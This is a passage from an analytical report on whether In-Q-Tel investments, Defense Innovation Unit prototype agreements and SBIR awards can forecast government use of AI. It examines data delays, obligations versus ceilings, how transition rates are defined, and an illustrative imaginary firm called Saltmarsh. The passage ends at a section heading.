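# Government Venture Investment and Procurement Records as Leading Indicators of AI Deployment

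## How public money becomes visible before a technology is used

Governments usually pay for a technology before their staff or soldiers use it, and many publish records of some of these payments. When a public fund buys shares in a young company, an agency gives it a research grant or a military service orders a prototype, the transaction can leave a dated record. Forecasters would like to use these records as leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the outcome of interest and improve forecasts of it. Building permits are a familiar example, since builders must obtain them before they build. For artificial intelligence (AI) in government, the outcome of interest is operational use, meaning regular use by government staff or forces in real work, as opposed to a test, pilot or purchase.

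Most of the evidence is American, because the United States publishes individual contract records on a known timetable. Much of it concerns the Defense Department, which since 2025 has also been called the Department of War. The newer name is a secondary designation under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), so searches of documents from 2026 may need both names.

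### In-Q-Tel, the Defense Innovation Unit and SBIR

In-Q-Tel is a government venture fund, a publicly financed body that invests in young companies. China's government guidance funds are broadly similar. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up In-Q-Tel in 1999, after senior officials concluded that the agency had fallen behind private industry in information technology. *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) described a private nonprofit corporation that typically put $500,000 to $2.5 million into a company, and no more than $5 million in total. Only about half of its deals included shares; the others paid for software licences or development work. In-Q-Tel has now made more than 750 investments and serves more than a dozen American intelligence and defence bodies, as well as Britain and Australia, according to its *IQT Celebrates 25 Years of Excellence in Innovation*.

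The Secretary of Defense founded the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015, with headquarters in Silicon Valley, to bring commercial technology into the armed forces faster than ordinary procurement allows. DIU buys prototypes through prototype agreements, contracts to build and test a prototype under "other transaction" authority, which exempts them from most procurement rules. Its former director, Beck (2024), reported 531 awards worth $2.4 billion, or about $4.5 million each, in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, testimony dated 2024 but written in 2025. DIU became a permanent field activity of the department in January 2026, and its new director has since begun to cut its technology portfolios from seven to three, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership*. Counts by portfolio will therefore not be consistent across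 2026.

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is much older and larger. Congress created it in 1982 amid worry that American industry was failing to turn research into products, according to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation*. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for small firms, and 11 agencies now do so. Phase I of an award tests feasibility, Phase II builds a prototype, and Phase III is follow-on work that the agency pays for from other funds. Precision Federal's *SBIR 2026 Reauthorization* puts Phase I awards at about $305,000 and Phase II awards at the Defense Department at about $2 million, but it is a vendor's page and so a weak source. SBIR and a smaller sister programme for work with universities have together paid more than $81 billion to over 34,000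 firms, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

### One product, from investment to use

Take an imaginary company, Saltmarsh, with twenty employees and AI software that picks out small boats in satellite images.

Saltmarsh's first public money comes from In-Q-Tel. The CIA draws up an unclassified list of problems, and In-Q-Tel looks for firms that could solve them. In-Q-Tel can make a deal without the agency's approval, although Molzahn found that the two coordinate closely. In-Q-Tel then lists Saltmarsh on its public portfolio page, but because it is a private corporation, no federal reporting deadline applies. If a CIA office wants to try the software, a central fund pays for a pilot, which in 2002 normally lasted 12 to 18 months. After a successful pilot, the agency signs a separate contract to buy the software. That contract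 may never become public, because the government's contract search covers only unclassified purchases. The portfolio entry can therefore be the only public trace of Saltmarsh's work for the intelligence agencies.

Saltmarsh next wins a Phase I award from the Air Force to test whether its method works in cloudy conditions. Air Force staff write the research topic and choose among the applicants. The Small Business Administration, which oversees SBIR across the government, lists each award in a public database, and the award should also appear in general federal spending records. The administration's annual report comes out much later. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still cited fiscal year 2022 as the latest year the report covered.

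The next step is a prototype agreement. DIU talks to a military partner, the Navy in this case, about its needs, checks that commercial products exist and publishes a short problem statement. Companies usually answer with no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, but *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that 85 percent of awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023 missed that target, averaging about 172 days. The problem statement therefore gives forecasters a useful sign of a military need months before the award, though it doesn't name a supplier. DIU's partners supplied more than 90 percent of the funds for its prototypes, so an agreement usually means that a military organisation is funding the test from its own budget.

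Building and testing the prototype should take 12 to 24 months. The Navy then decides whether to give Saltmarsh a production award, a follow-on contract to buy or field the technology. If companies competed for the prototype, the Navy may skip a second competition. The wait between a finished prototype and a production award varies a great deal. DIU arranged two prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy that were complete in 2019, and one of them reached a production contract in 2023. For a set of tools that helps soldiers use open-source data for targeting, the wait was about a year.

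The Navy can write the production award in either of two legal forms, and one is easier for outsiders to find. Federal data flag follow-on production agreements made under other transaction authority, but GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that they have no reliable flag for standard contracts that grew out of a prototype. When the department listed such contracts by hand for fiscal year 2023, it counted 48, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts. The gap in the data is large, since ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined had moved or planned to move from prototype agreements to standard contracts. In fiscal year 2024 the department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements, but the ratio is not a success rate because the second figure leaves out production under standard contracts.

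A production award can run out after a year or two. A program of record lasts longer because it is an acquisition programme with its own approved, continuing line in the defence budget. A military service proposes the line and Congress funds it, and both steps appear in published budget documents unless the programme is classified. Only 16 of the 52 DIU-backed products with follow-on contracts by 2022 had entered a program of record, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo*. The 2026 law that renewed SBIR links an early award to this late stage. It allows awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already held a Phase II award, provided other funds match the sum. At the Defense Department, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the service's budget plan. Such an award should be more useful to a forecaster than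 an ordinary Phase II, though the scheme is too new to have a record.

The last stage is operational use, when Navy analysts open the software each morning and act on what it finds. This depends on commanders, the analysts, and the security officials who must allow the software onto military networks. West (2026), DIU's current director, testified in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* that commercial products often stall at the security step. No database records when regular use begins. Outsiders learn of it from audits, testimony, journalism, and civilian agencies' published inventories of AI uses, which leave out classified and sensitive work.

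Products do not always follow this order. DIU took on the targeting tools partly because its military partner had already planned money for a later purchase, so the budget decision came before the prototype. The Space Development Agency intends to put satellites into service under prototype agreements alone, so a forecaster who waited for a production award would miss them.

### Obligation and ceiling

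Most large contracts have a ceiling, which is the most that may be spent under the contract, and obligations, which are the sums the government has legally committed to pay. Suppose the Navy gives Saltmarsh a five-year production award with a ceiling of $60 million. It obligates $3 million on signing for a first batch of licences, another $5 million in the second year, and nothing in the third. The company's press release announced a $60 million contract, but the Navy has committed only $8 million, or 13 percent of that. The obligations show how much of the ceiling the Navy has chosen to use, and the absence of any in the third year is probably the most useful fact in the file.

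In practice, the gap between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated can be wider. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion. GAO reported that, after technical trouble and a cut in the programme, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, about 6 percent of the original ceiling, and was planning a new competition for the next version. The two amounts also get mixed up in official publications. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* gives $5.5 billion in one place as the "total value" of follow-on contracts and in another as their ceiling. The figure is a ceiling, so it is not comparable with the $1.7 billion that DIU and its partners obligated for prototypes.

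### Where the records are and how late they come

Two public websites carry most of the American data. SAM.gov holds the contract records. It replaced the older Federal Procurement Data System for public searches on 24 February 2026 and requires a free account, according to the General Services Administration's page *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. USAspending, which the Treasury runs, combines contracts with grants, loans and agency accounts. Most of the information on delays below comes from the Treasury's guide to the site, *About the Data* (2025).

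| Record | What it contains | Delay before the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel portfolio page | Company names, some case stories | No fixed deadline |
| DIU solicitation | The problem to solve, no supplier | None; it precedes the award |
| Contract, most civilian agencies | Supplier, obligation, dates, short description | About 5 days; longer for some urgent purchases |
| Contract or prototype agreement, Defense Department | The same | 90 days |
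| Grant | Recipient, obligation, purpose | About two weeks |
| Subcontract or subgrant of $30,000 or more | Recipient and sum, as the main contractor reports them | End of the following month |
| Budget documents | Planned spending by budget line | Yearly, normally before the spending |

Defence contract records are published after 90 days to protect military operations, according to the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability*. Only government users can apply to see the missing months on SAM.gov, according to the site's *Contract Award Data* page. Large contracts are a partial exception, because the department announces awards above about $9 million on the day it makes them, according to Subramanian, head of the procurement-software vendor Sweetspot. Saltmarsh's prototype agreement would be too small for that. If the Navy signed it on 1 March, the record would appear around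 30 May. That delay is tolerable for a prototype phase of one to two years. The greater danger is misreading the newest data, because a chart drawn on 30 May shows almost no defence awards after 1 March, however much the department has bought. SBIR data have a similarly misleading dip because the programme's legal authority lapsed from the end of September 2025 until 13 April 2026.

Omission is a bigger problem than delay. Agencies do not have to report purchases below a threshold, which was $10,000 in 2022 for most goods and services, so an office's trial of a few AI subscriptions may not appear in the records. Descriptions are often poor, and according to the Treasury's guide, some consist of administrative codes or lack meaningful information. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found 806 federal contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine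 learning, but warned that its search would miss contracts in which AI was one part of a wider service. It also found that Defense Department contracts with DataRobot, an AI company, were more likely than those of the Department of Homeland Security to show no payment amount. Supplier names can also mislead, because a contractor may build on a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure and bill for it under its own name.

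Prototype agreements can also be hard to trace to the company doing the work. About half the money goes through consortia, groups of companies under a managing organisation that passes work on to members. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 395 of the 2,431 relevant records that GAO checked named the managing organisation instead of the member doing the work. If Saltmarsh had got its agreement through a consortium, a search for its name could have found nothing.

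Agencies correct and add to contract records for years, so a record that looks complete today may have been blank or wrong when a forecaster would have needed it. A fair test of an indicator on past data therefore uses only the records as they appeared on the date of the forecast.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether an award "led to deployment" depends on what counts as deployment, and official figures often do not show whether a technology was used. Programmes tend to report transition, the move from a research or prototype award to a follow-on contract or to use, but each defines it differently.

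A follow-on contract is the easiest outcome to count. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) uses such contracts to calculate its published transition rate, which was 51 percent in 2023. It counts a product as transitioned when the prototype succeeds and results in a production or service contract with a government body. Several kinds of contract qualify, including a listing on the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue from which agencies may order. A listing allows the Navy to buy Saltmarsh's software but does not require any agency to buy it.

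A technology is available to users when the software is installed and the analysts have accounts, or when the drones have reached the unit. Beck described a flight simulator, built from commercial gaming software, that was going out to every Air Force pilot training base, but a base can have the simulator without using it. His successor, West, has set a stricter standard than a signed contract, calling technology in the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters", though this still describes availability rather than use. If DIU starts to count this way, its future transition rates will not be comparable with the 51 percent.

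Operational use is what forecasters of AI deployment want to predict, and it can begin before a follow-on contract is awarded. In a DIU project called Harmonious Rook, companies used AI and commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. Officials told GAO that by November 2024, three of the project's four prototypes were supplying data that supported operations in several organisations while still under prototype agreements. Anyone measuring success by follow-on contracts would have counted those three as not yet successful.

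### Four questions to ask of an indicator

Suppose 40 AI products receive prototype agreements and 12 of them are in operational use five years later. Another eight come into use with no such agreement on record.

Here, operational use followed the signal in 12 of 40 cases, or 30 percent. The other 28 were false positives. The rate depends on the chosen outcome and period. It might well be 50 percent if the outcome were follow-on contracts, and it might be close to zero if the limit were two years.

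Eight of the twenty products that came into use gave no signal, so the indicator had a false-negative rate of 40 percent. The true rate is hard to establish for AI with security uses, because secrecy can hide both the award and the use.

Lead time is the interval between the signal and operational use. For a forecaster, it starts when the record becomes public. If Saltmarsh's software enters regular use 30 months after the Navy signs the prototype agreement, the 90-day publication delay leaves a forecaster 27 months of warning.

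The hardest test for a government record is whether it adds to information already public. Companies that win government awards tend to have more staff, more investors and better products than those that do not, and anyone can look most of that up. If those facts alone would have led a careful forecaster to give the 40 products an average 27 percent chance of use, the agreements added only three percentage points, far less than the 30 percent success rate suggests. If Saltmarsh had announced its Navy agreement in March, the official record in May would add only the sum and the exact terms.

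## What In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit report about their own awards

In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) both put their success rate at about half. Outsiders cannot check In-Q-Tel's figure, and DIU's data also support a rate of 14 percent, so a forecaster cannot safely assume that an AI product with their backing has an even chance of reaching government users.

### In-Q-Tel's pilots and adoptions

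In-Q-Tel's clearest figures are a "pilot rate" of about 70 percent and an "adoption rate" of about 50 percent, which Jenny Irvine, its vice president of technology, gave at an aerospace forum in January 2026 (Aerospace America, *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*, 2026). In a pilot, a government partner tests or evaluates the product. German (2025), who interviewed In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, describes adoption in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* as permanent use by agency staff after the test. This is closer to operational use than DIU's measure, which requires only a contract. The definition doesn't specify how many people must use a product, or whether it still counts if the agency later drops it.

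If both rates refer to the same investments, and agencies pilot every product before adopting it, then they adopt 50 of every 70 products they pilot, or 71 percent. News of a pilot should therefore raise a forecast of adoption well above the rate for an investment alone, but such news seldom becomes public.

For its 25th anniversary in 2024, In-Q-Tel announced that it had transferred nearly 500 technologies to its government partners from more than 750 investments. The ratio is about 67 percent, but it is not a success rate, because a single investment can yield several technologies. A company that supplies the CIA with a search tool and a translation tool might count as one investment and two technologies. This could explain why the ratio is higher than In-Q-Tel's other headline figure. If half of the 750 investments led to adoption, those 375 would need to have supplied an average of only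 1.3 technologies each to reach 500.

It is also unclear which investments the 50 percent covers, and the answer could make a large difference to the adoption rate for mature investments. Irvine said that In-Q-Tel makes around 80 investments a year, and the total had passed 850 by April 2026, according to Rubinson (2026), in *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*. At that pace, roughly 240 of them, or 28 percent, would be less than three years old. In-Q-Tel has aimed to bring products to market within three years of investing, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013), so many of these young investments may still lead to adoption. If the 50 percent covers all 850 and agencies have not yet adopted anything from the latest 240, the 425 adoptions would all come from the 610 older investments, a rate of 70 percent. If In-Q-Tel had already left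 the young investments out of its calculation, the rate for mature ones would be 50 percent.

In-Q-Tel also backs only about 8 percent of the nearly 1,000 companies it reviews each year. The share was lower two decades ago, when Molzahn reported about 600 business plans and ten funded start-ups a year. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because companies sent in the 600 plans themselves, while In-Q-Tel now has staff who search the press for promising firms and call them.

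Bowsher plans to change In-Q-Tel's selection again, making fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy and military supply under attack, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026). Larger investments chosen around a stated government need might lead to adoption more often than the old ones, or less often if the needs are harder to meet. Either way, the adoption rate from 25 years of small, scattered investments is a poor guide to how the new ones will do.

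### What outsiders can check

In-Q-Tel says it publicly announces most of the companies it invests in but will never announce some others. The total it has invested is also secret, though German estimated it from tax filings at $1.8 billion or more. In-Q-Tel publishes company names and selected success stories, including that of the mapping company Keyhole. It does not publish a list showing which investments led to adoption, by which agency and when, so outsiders cannot recompute the 50 percent figure.

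The companies often cannot say which agencies they work with. Peter Hadrovic runs a firm that makes a microphone worn on a back tooth, which In-Q-Tel backed in 2009. He told German that he was not selling it "to anybody who I can say I'm selling it to". Another In-Q-Tel company, Altaeros, builds an unmanned balloon that carries a communications antenna. The balloon tore apart in a demonstration. The interested agency, which German could not name, then suggested a stronger fabric, and the next version worked.

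Secrecy can therefore hide both the investment and the purchase. The unannounced companies may also have the closest ties to an agency, and so be the most likely to have their products adopted. If so, the adoption rate is below 50 percent for the announced companies, which are the only ones a forecaster can see.

Two outside studies examined In-Q-Tel more closely in its early years. Congress ordered the first, and the CIA chose the reviewers, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). The panel of 30 business executives and its staff held more than 100 interviews over six months, and the findings appeared in Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001). By then, In-Q-Tel had assessed over 750 proposals and found 23 projects that met its criteria.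 Five technologies were available for the CIA to use or see demonstrated, and three had reached a pilot, including an electronic briefing tool for the president-elect.

Three pilots from 23 projects is a rate of 13 percent, far below the 70 percent Irvine reported 25 years later. The panel still called the progress impressive for a two-year-old venture and noted that venture investors usually wait about five years before judging results. Any young portfolio's success rate will look poor because its investments have not had that long to produce results.

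The panel could not settle whether In-Q-Tel worked, partly because Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each judged success differently, and In-Q-Tel had already gone through two sets of measures. It also found that a new product might need approval from as many as six CIA boards before it could join the agency's computer systems, a process In-Q-Tel did not control. A low adoption rate could therefore mean that In-Q-Tel had chosen badly, or that it had chosen good products that the CIA could not adopt. The cause matters less than the outcome to a forecaster of operational use, but it affects whether an old rate will hold after an agency changes its approval rules. Readers of the main report could not trace individual investments because the details were in a separate annex.

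For the second study, an Air Force master's thesis titled *Government Venture Capital*, Belko (2004) interviewed managers at 13 companies backed by In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel staff helped arrange the interviews. He asked whether the fund had created business relationships that would not otherwise have existed, and what the companies valued in its support. Their answers suggested that it had brought in firms that were not seeking government customers, and firms with useful products that could not find the right people inside the agencies. Managers also credited In-Q-Tel's technical vetting, contacts and money with helping their companies succeed.

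This is weak evidence that the funding itself helps companies (treatment), rather than that the funder picks stronger ones (selection), because the people who gave it had all received the money and the fund had helped to find them. Belko knew of no earlier study that had objectively analysed the performance of government-backed venture funds, and he did not set out to measure how many products agencies adopted. For adoption rates, the public still has to rely on what In-Q-Tel itself reports.

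### How 14 percent and 51 percent describe the same record

DIU publishes much more. From fiscal year 2016 through fiscal year 2023, it signed 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them (14 percent) led to production awards. Yet DIU reported a transition rate of 51 percent for the same period, and GAO repeated both sets of figures in its 2025 audit without suggesting that they conflict.

The figures have different denominators, so they do not conflict. DIU organises its work in projects, each built around one military problem, and often signs agreements with several companies to try different solutions. GAO explains the 51 percent as a share of projects with at least one completed prototype. DIU therefore leaves out every project in which no company has finished yet, and counts a project with four companies once.

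The Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023) contains enough numbers to follow the calculation from one rate to the other. DIU had 52 transitions by September 2022.

| Denominator, September 2022 | Number | 52 transitions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements signed | 360 | 14% |
| Projects started | 157 | 33% |
| Projects with at least one completed prototype | about 111 | 47%, the rate DIU published |
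| Projects with every prototype finished | 57 | 91% |

The figure of 111 is inferred by dividing 52 by 47 percent. It falls, as it should, between the 57 projects that DIU had entirely finished and the 157 it had started. The 91 percent is meaningless as a success rate, since many of the 52 products came from projects in which other companies were still at work. But it shows how much the choice of denominator can change the rate for the same number of successes.

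The published rate also mixes units, because the 52 and the 62 are counts of products while the denominator is a count of projects. A project that yields two production awards adds two to the numerator but only one to the denominator. Among the ten transitions of fiscal year 2023, for example, the Defense Innovation Unit listed two drones from one project and two suppliers of cyber-threat data from another. The share of projects that led to at least one production award must therefore be lower than 51 percent, though the published numbers are not enough to calculate how much lower.

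The rate per project suits a forecast that the military will buy a kind of product, and the rate per agreement suits a forecast that it will buy from a particular company. Suppose the Navy tests boat-detection software from three companies, including the imaginary Saltmarsh, and then buys from one of them. The project has succeeded, and anyone who forecast that the Navy would buy such software was right. But a forecast that it would buy from Saltmarsh had only one chance in three, even in this successful project. Investors and journalists who follow a named company usually want the rate per agreement, but DIU's publicity gives the rate per project.

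### Prototypes that are still waiting for a buyer

Both rates suffer from right-censoring, meaning that outcomes for recent cases may still occur after the data end. This affects the 14 percent rate most. DIU signed 171 of the 450 agreements in the last two years of the period. Most of those companies had hardly had time to finish a prototype, let alone win a production award, but the calculation counts them all as failures.

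The 51 percent figure avoids much of this problem because it counts a project only when a prototype is complete. But the Navy's small undersea drone, completed in 2019 and not bought until 2023, still counted against DIU's transition rate for about four years. The resulting contract was worth up to $350 million, the largest to come out of a DIU project until then, according to Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024). A count that ended in 2022 would have recorded the project as a false positive. The project's other prototype was still available for the Navy to buy.

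The 51 percent rate may also be too optimistic. A forecaster normally wants to know a project's chances on the day DIU signs the agreement, before anyone knows whether the prototype will be finished. If DIU leaves out projects whose companies gave up or whose military partner withdrew, its rate overstates those chances.

One rough correction is to compare the transitions so far with the agreements DIU had signed two years earlier, because those companies have had time to build something. The table does this with figures from the annual reports and from Beck, who testified that in fiscal year 2024 DIU signed another 81 agreements, recorded 13 more transitions and reached a cumulative rate of 56 percent.

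| End of fiscal year | Transitions so far | Share of all agreements signed | Share of agreements signed at least two years before | DIU's published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | 13% | 23% | 41% |
| 2022 | 52 | 14% | 25% | 47% |
| 2023 | 62 | 14% | 22% | 51% |
| 2024 | 75 | 14% | 21% | 56% |

DIU's published rate rose by 15 points in three years, but the share of all agreements hardly moved, and the corrected share has drifted down since 2022. The published rate therefore doesn't show that a company signing with DIU in 2024 had a better chance than one signing in 2021.

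A cumulative rate of this kind tends to climb as a programme ages and buyers take up its old prototypes, even if the programme gets no better at choosing them, and this probably explains the rise. Dividing the transitions by the published rate suggests that the number of projects with a completed prototype grew by 23, from about 111 in 2022 to about 134 in 2024. DIU also recorded 23 transitions in those two years. Some of those awards probably went to prototypes from years earlier, like the undersea drone, and some projects probably produced several, so the matching figures don't show that nearly every newly finished project led to a production award.

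The two-year correction is crude because some products move faster and others take much longer, so the eventual share could be higher than 21 percent. With a three-year gap, the figure for 2024 would be 27 percent. If new DIU agreements resemble the old ones, 20 to 30 percent seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that a company with a new agreement will receive a production award. For a project that already has a finished prototype, about 50 percent is reasonable, though neither figure is an estimate of operational use.

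### The six projects that GAO examined

GAO also looked at six projects in detail. It chose one from each of DIU's technology areas and favoured expensive ones, so the sample is not representative, but it helps explain the rates.

| Project | Agreements | Position by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Threat Telemetry: data on hostile activity online | 4 | Three production awards from US Cyber Command |
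| Small Class Unmanned Undersea Vehicle | 2 | One Navy production contract |
| Real-Time Information and Effects: open-source data for targeting | 1 | One production agreement |
| Blended Wing Body: a fuel-saving aircraft design | 2 | One Air Force contract for further prototyping |
| Harmonious Rook: detection of interference with satellite navigation | 4 | Three prototypes in use, no production award listed |
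| Hybrid Space Architecture: communication across satellite networks | 9 | No production award listed |

Five of the 22 agreements (23 percent) had led to production, compared with three of the six projects (50 percent). DIU's full record also has a gap between the two rates, for the same reason. The satellite project alone accounts for nine agreements.

The aircraft is a borderline case under DIU's definition, which requires a production or service contract. GAO describes one of the two efforts as having "transitioned", but the new contract pays for another prototype. A generous count that included the aircraft would put the success rate at four projects in six. Harmonious Rook was probably the clearest success of the six for a forecaster of operational use, but it doesn't count toward DIU's rate because it had no production award.

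In five of the six projects, DIU had documented a possible route to production before it signed an agreement. US Cyber Command was ready to pay for the cyber-threat prototypes and the follow-on work, and it later bought from three of the four companies. As with the targeting tools, the demand existed before the prototype agreement, which was the first public sign of it.

An agreement could still be a useful indicator without causing the purchase, as long as it reveals something that other public sources do not, such as a military office's private intention to buy. But the chances of a purchase would then differ a great deal between agreements. One with a committed buyer and planned money deserves a higher probability than one that explores an interesting idea, and an average of all 450 mixes the two. The mix may also be changing, because every DIU project must now have what Beck called a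 "pathway to scale", a partnership with a military service or another body that could buy in quantity. If DIU applies the rule strictly, newer agreements should lead to purchases more often than older ones did.

### Small purchases, lasting programmes and AI

DIU's transition rate counts every transition equally, whatever its size. Acquisition Talk's *Highlights from Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 annual report* (2022) pointed out that the definition sets no minimum for money or impact, but added that a customer's willingness to pay is some evidence of the product's value. In its 2022 report, DIU itself criticised the SBIR programme's loose definition of success, which counts any follow-on dollar.

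The contracts behind the rate vary greatly in value. The ten transitions of fiscal year 2023 raised the total ceiling of DIU's follow-on contracts from $4.9 billion to $5.5 billion, and the undersea drone accounted for more than half of the increase. Ceilings again overstate what the government has agreed to spend. After its DIU prototype, the defence software company Vannevar Labs (2024) announced a production contract worth up to $99 million, of which the government had obligated $16 million. Even a catalogue listing, the weakest kind of transition, can bring substantial sales. DIU reports that Saildrone, which makes an ocean-going drone, had $7.4 million in sales through the General Services Administration's catalogue in the first four months of its listing.

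Entry into a program of record is a stricter test. By September 2022, 16 products had passed it, equal to 31 percent of the 52 with follow-on contracts but only about 4 percent of all 360 agreements. Both figures are heavily right-censored, because a third of the 52 products had won their follow-on contracts that same year and a new budget line takes longer than that to arrange. Still, lasting adoption is much rarer than a first production award.

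The record for AI is thin. DIU's AI portfolio held 41 of the 360 agreements by September 2022, or 11 percent, with $113.9 million in obligations. The annual reports list at least three AI-portfolio products among the 27 transitions of fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or at least 11 percent. The first, from Accrete, collects and translates publicly available material to help officials spot investments by hostile states. Its prototype cost $1.9 million, and the production agreement has a ceiling of $23.6 million over five years. The second, from C3 AI, predicts fuel use to help plan military flights. The third, which Teleidoscope delivered in 18 months, recognises aircraft in camera images for the air defence of Washington. DIU says $16.77 million from a special fund for quick purchases brought the cameras into service several years sooner.

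On this evidence, AI products have moved to production about as often as DIU's other products. But three cases are too few to support a separate rate for AI, and DIU files a good deal of AI under other portfolios. One of the 2023 transitions in the autonomy portfolio, for example, was software that lets long-range missiles coordinate with each other and react to losses in flight. For now, it seems better to start an AI forecast from DIU's overall rate, with a wide margin, than to calculate a separate one.

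### The companies that were passed over

To tell whether an award helps predict deployment, a forecaster would need to compare these rates with how often similar technologies reached users without an award, which neither In-Q-Tel nor DIU reports. Better denominators would make the rates more accurate but would not provide that comparison.

DIU received 9,264 proposals between fiscal years 2016 and 2024 and signed 531 agreements, about one for every 17 proposals. Some of the losing companies will have sold their products to the armed forces by another route. DIU's published record is compatible with either 20 percent or 2 percent of the strong losing products having reached production. At 20 percent, which is about the corrected rate for winners, DIU's choice would give a forecaster almost no information about a single company. At 2 percent, a DIU agreement would be one of the best public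 signals available.

DIU invites the more promising companies to present their ideas before it chooses whom to fund. The companies that presented and lost would make a much better comparison group than all the losers, many of whose proposals must have been weak or irrelevant. Those that presented addressed the same military problem as the winners in the same year and had passed the same first check. DIU knows which companies these are, and a researcher with that list could look for their later contracts.

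The comparison would be harder for In-Q-Tel, which passes over more than 900 companies a year but writes up its research on them for the intelligence agencies. Bowsher told German about a CIA official who valued In-Q-Tel because it had usually briefed him on a new technology months before others raised it. An agency might well read such a briefing and buy from a company that In-Q-Tel had declined to fund. A high adoption rate among the declined companies would show that the investment is a weak signal, but it would also hide some of In-Q-Tel's influence on what the agencies use.

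Both organisations have defended their rates on other grounds. DIU officials told GAO that a transition rate of roughly 50 percent reflected a reasonable level of risk, since a prototype can work well and still fail to get long-term funding. Irvine called In-Q-Tel's 50 percent rate very high for such early-stage technology. The speaker for GAO said in a Federal News Network interview about the audit that the number of prototypes reaching production "showed the model worked".

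This is a sensible argument about management, since an organisation whose every prototype led to a purchase would probably be testing only things the military was sure to buy anyway. But it is hard to say why 50 percent is reasonable and not, for instance, 30 or 70. GAO found that DIU had set a target for transitions in some years but not in others, and in September 2024 it still had no measurable goals for its new strategy. The defence is also about how much failure a programme should accept, so a forecaster could agree with it and still not know whether Saltmarsh's prototype agreement had improved the company's chances.

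## Tracing small-business research awards to later contracts

Because SBIR awards and most later contracts are public, outsiders can check what followed an award, which they cannot do for In-Q-Tel's investments. Three groups of researchers have followed the Defense Department's SBIR firms or projects and found success rates from 9 to 63 percent, mostly because they counted different things as success. The high rates include firms that later held almost any government contract, often for more research. The low rates include only projects or firms that won money specifically to continue their SBIR work, which is closer to what a forecaster of AI deployment wants to know.

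### How researchers make the link

No official record connects an SBIR award to its results, so researchers have to link them themselves. They search later federal contracts for the firms that won awards, using the identification code the government gives each supplier. Some award records lack the code. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), an audit covering more than 33,000 awards, filled in the missing codes by matching company names against a second register. Such a search can easily miss a firm that changes its name or owner.

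Even the number of firms is uncertain. The fullest study is the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which also covers STTR, the sister programme for work with universities. In one chapter, the review reports 5,919 firms with defence awards between 2012 and 2020. In another, which uses the Small Business Administration's database, it reports 6,093 between 2012 and 2023. Three more years should have added far more than 174 firms, so companies are probably separated differently in the two sets of records.

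After matching the firms, researchers look for Phase III codes, which officials can enter in the contract record to mark follow-on work. A marked contract is the most direct public evidence that a buyer wanted the technology. Some then add subcontracts to catch firms that sell to the military through another company.

### Where the links fail

Suppose that Saltmarsh, the imaginary maker of boat-detection software, finishes a Phase II project and the Navy buys the result. If the contracting officer leaves the optional Phase III field blank, a researcher who relies on the codes will record a failure. GAO left Phase III out of its 2025 analysis because it had earlier found that it could not reliably match contracts marked as Phase III to the original awards. The National Academies found that the military services define and code Phase III differently, and that some note it only in a contract's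 description or an internal file.

The Navy might also get the software inside a patrol aircraft, from a large contractor that hired Saltmarsh as a subcontractor, licensed its patent or bought the company. The committee considers this the usual way SBIR technology reaches the field. Subcontract records are patchy, and the licence and the takeover would not appear in contract data. Because a small firm can rarely supply a major weapon on its own, the most valuable successes may be among the hardest to trace.

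Matching by firm also produces false successes. If Saltmarsh's boat detector fails but the Army buys its unrelated mapping tool, an analyst counting later contracts will wrongly attribute that sale to the SBIR award. This matters most for firms with many projects, such as Charles River Analytics, which has held awards for ship-maintenance data, career planning for soldiers, sensors for divers and "smart fabrics". From fiscal year 2012 to 2021 it received $154 million in Phase I and II money and $16 million in marked Phase III contracts. It also had about $190 million in other direct defence contracts, and nobody outside the firm and its customers can easily tell how much of that came from the SBIR work.

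Comparing the wording of projects and contracts could remove some of these errors. The National Academies used this method to match Phase I awards to Phase II awards, because the official database has no common identifier for the two, titles change between them, and some firms skip Phase I. None of the three studies extended it to later purchases, whose descriptions often have too little detail to compare.

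### What the three studies counted

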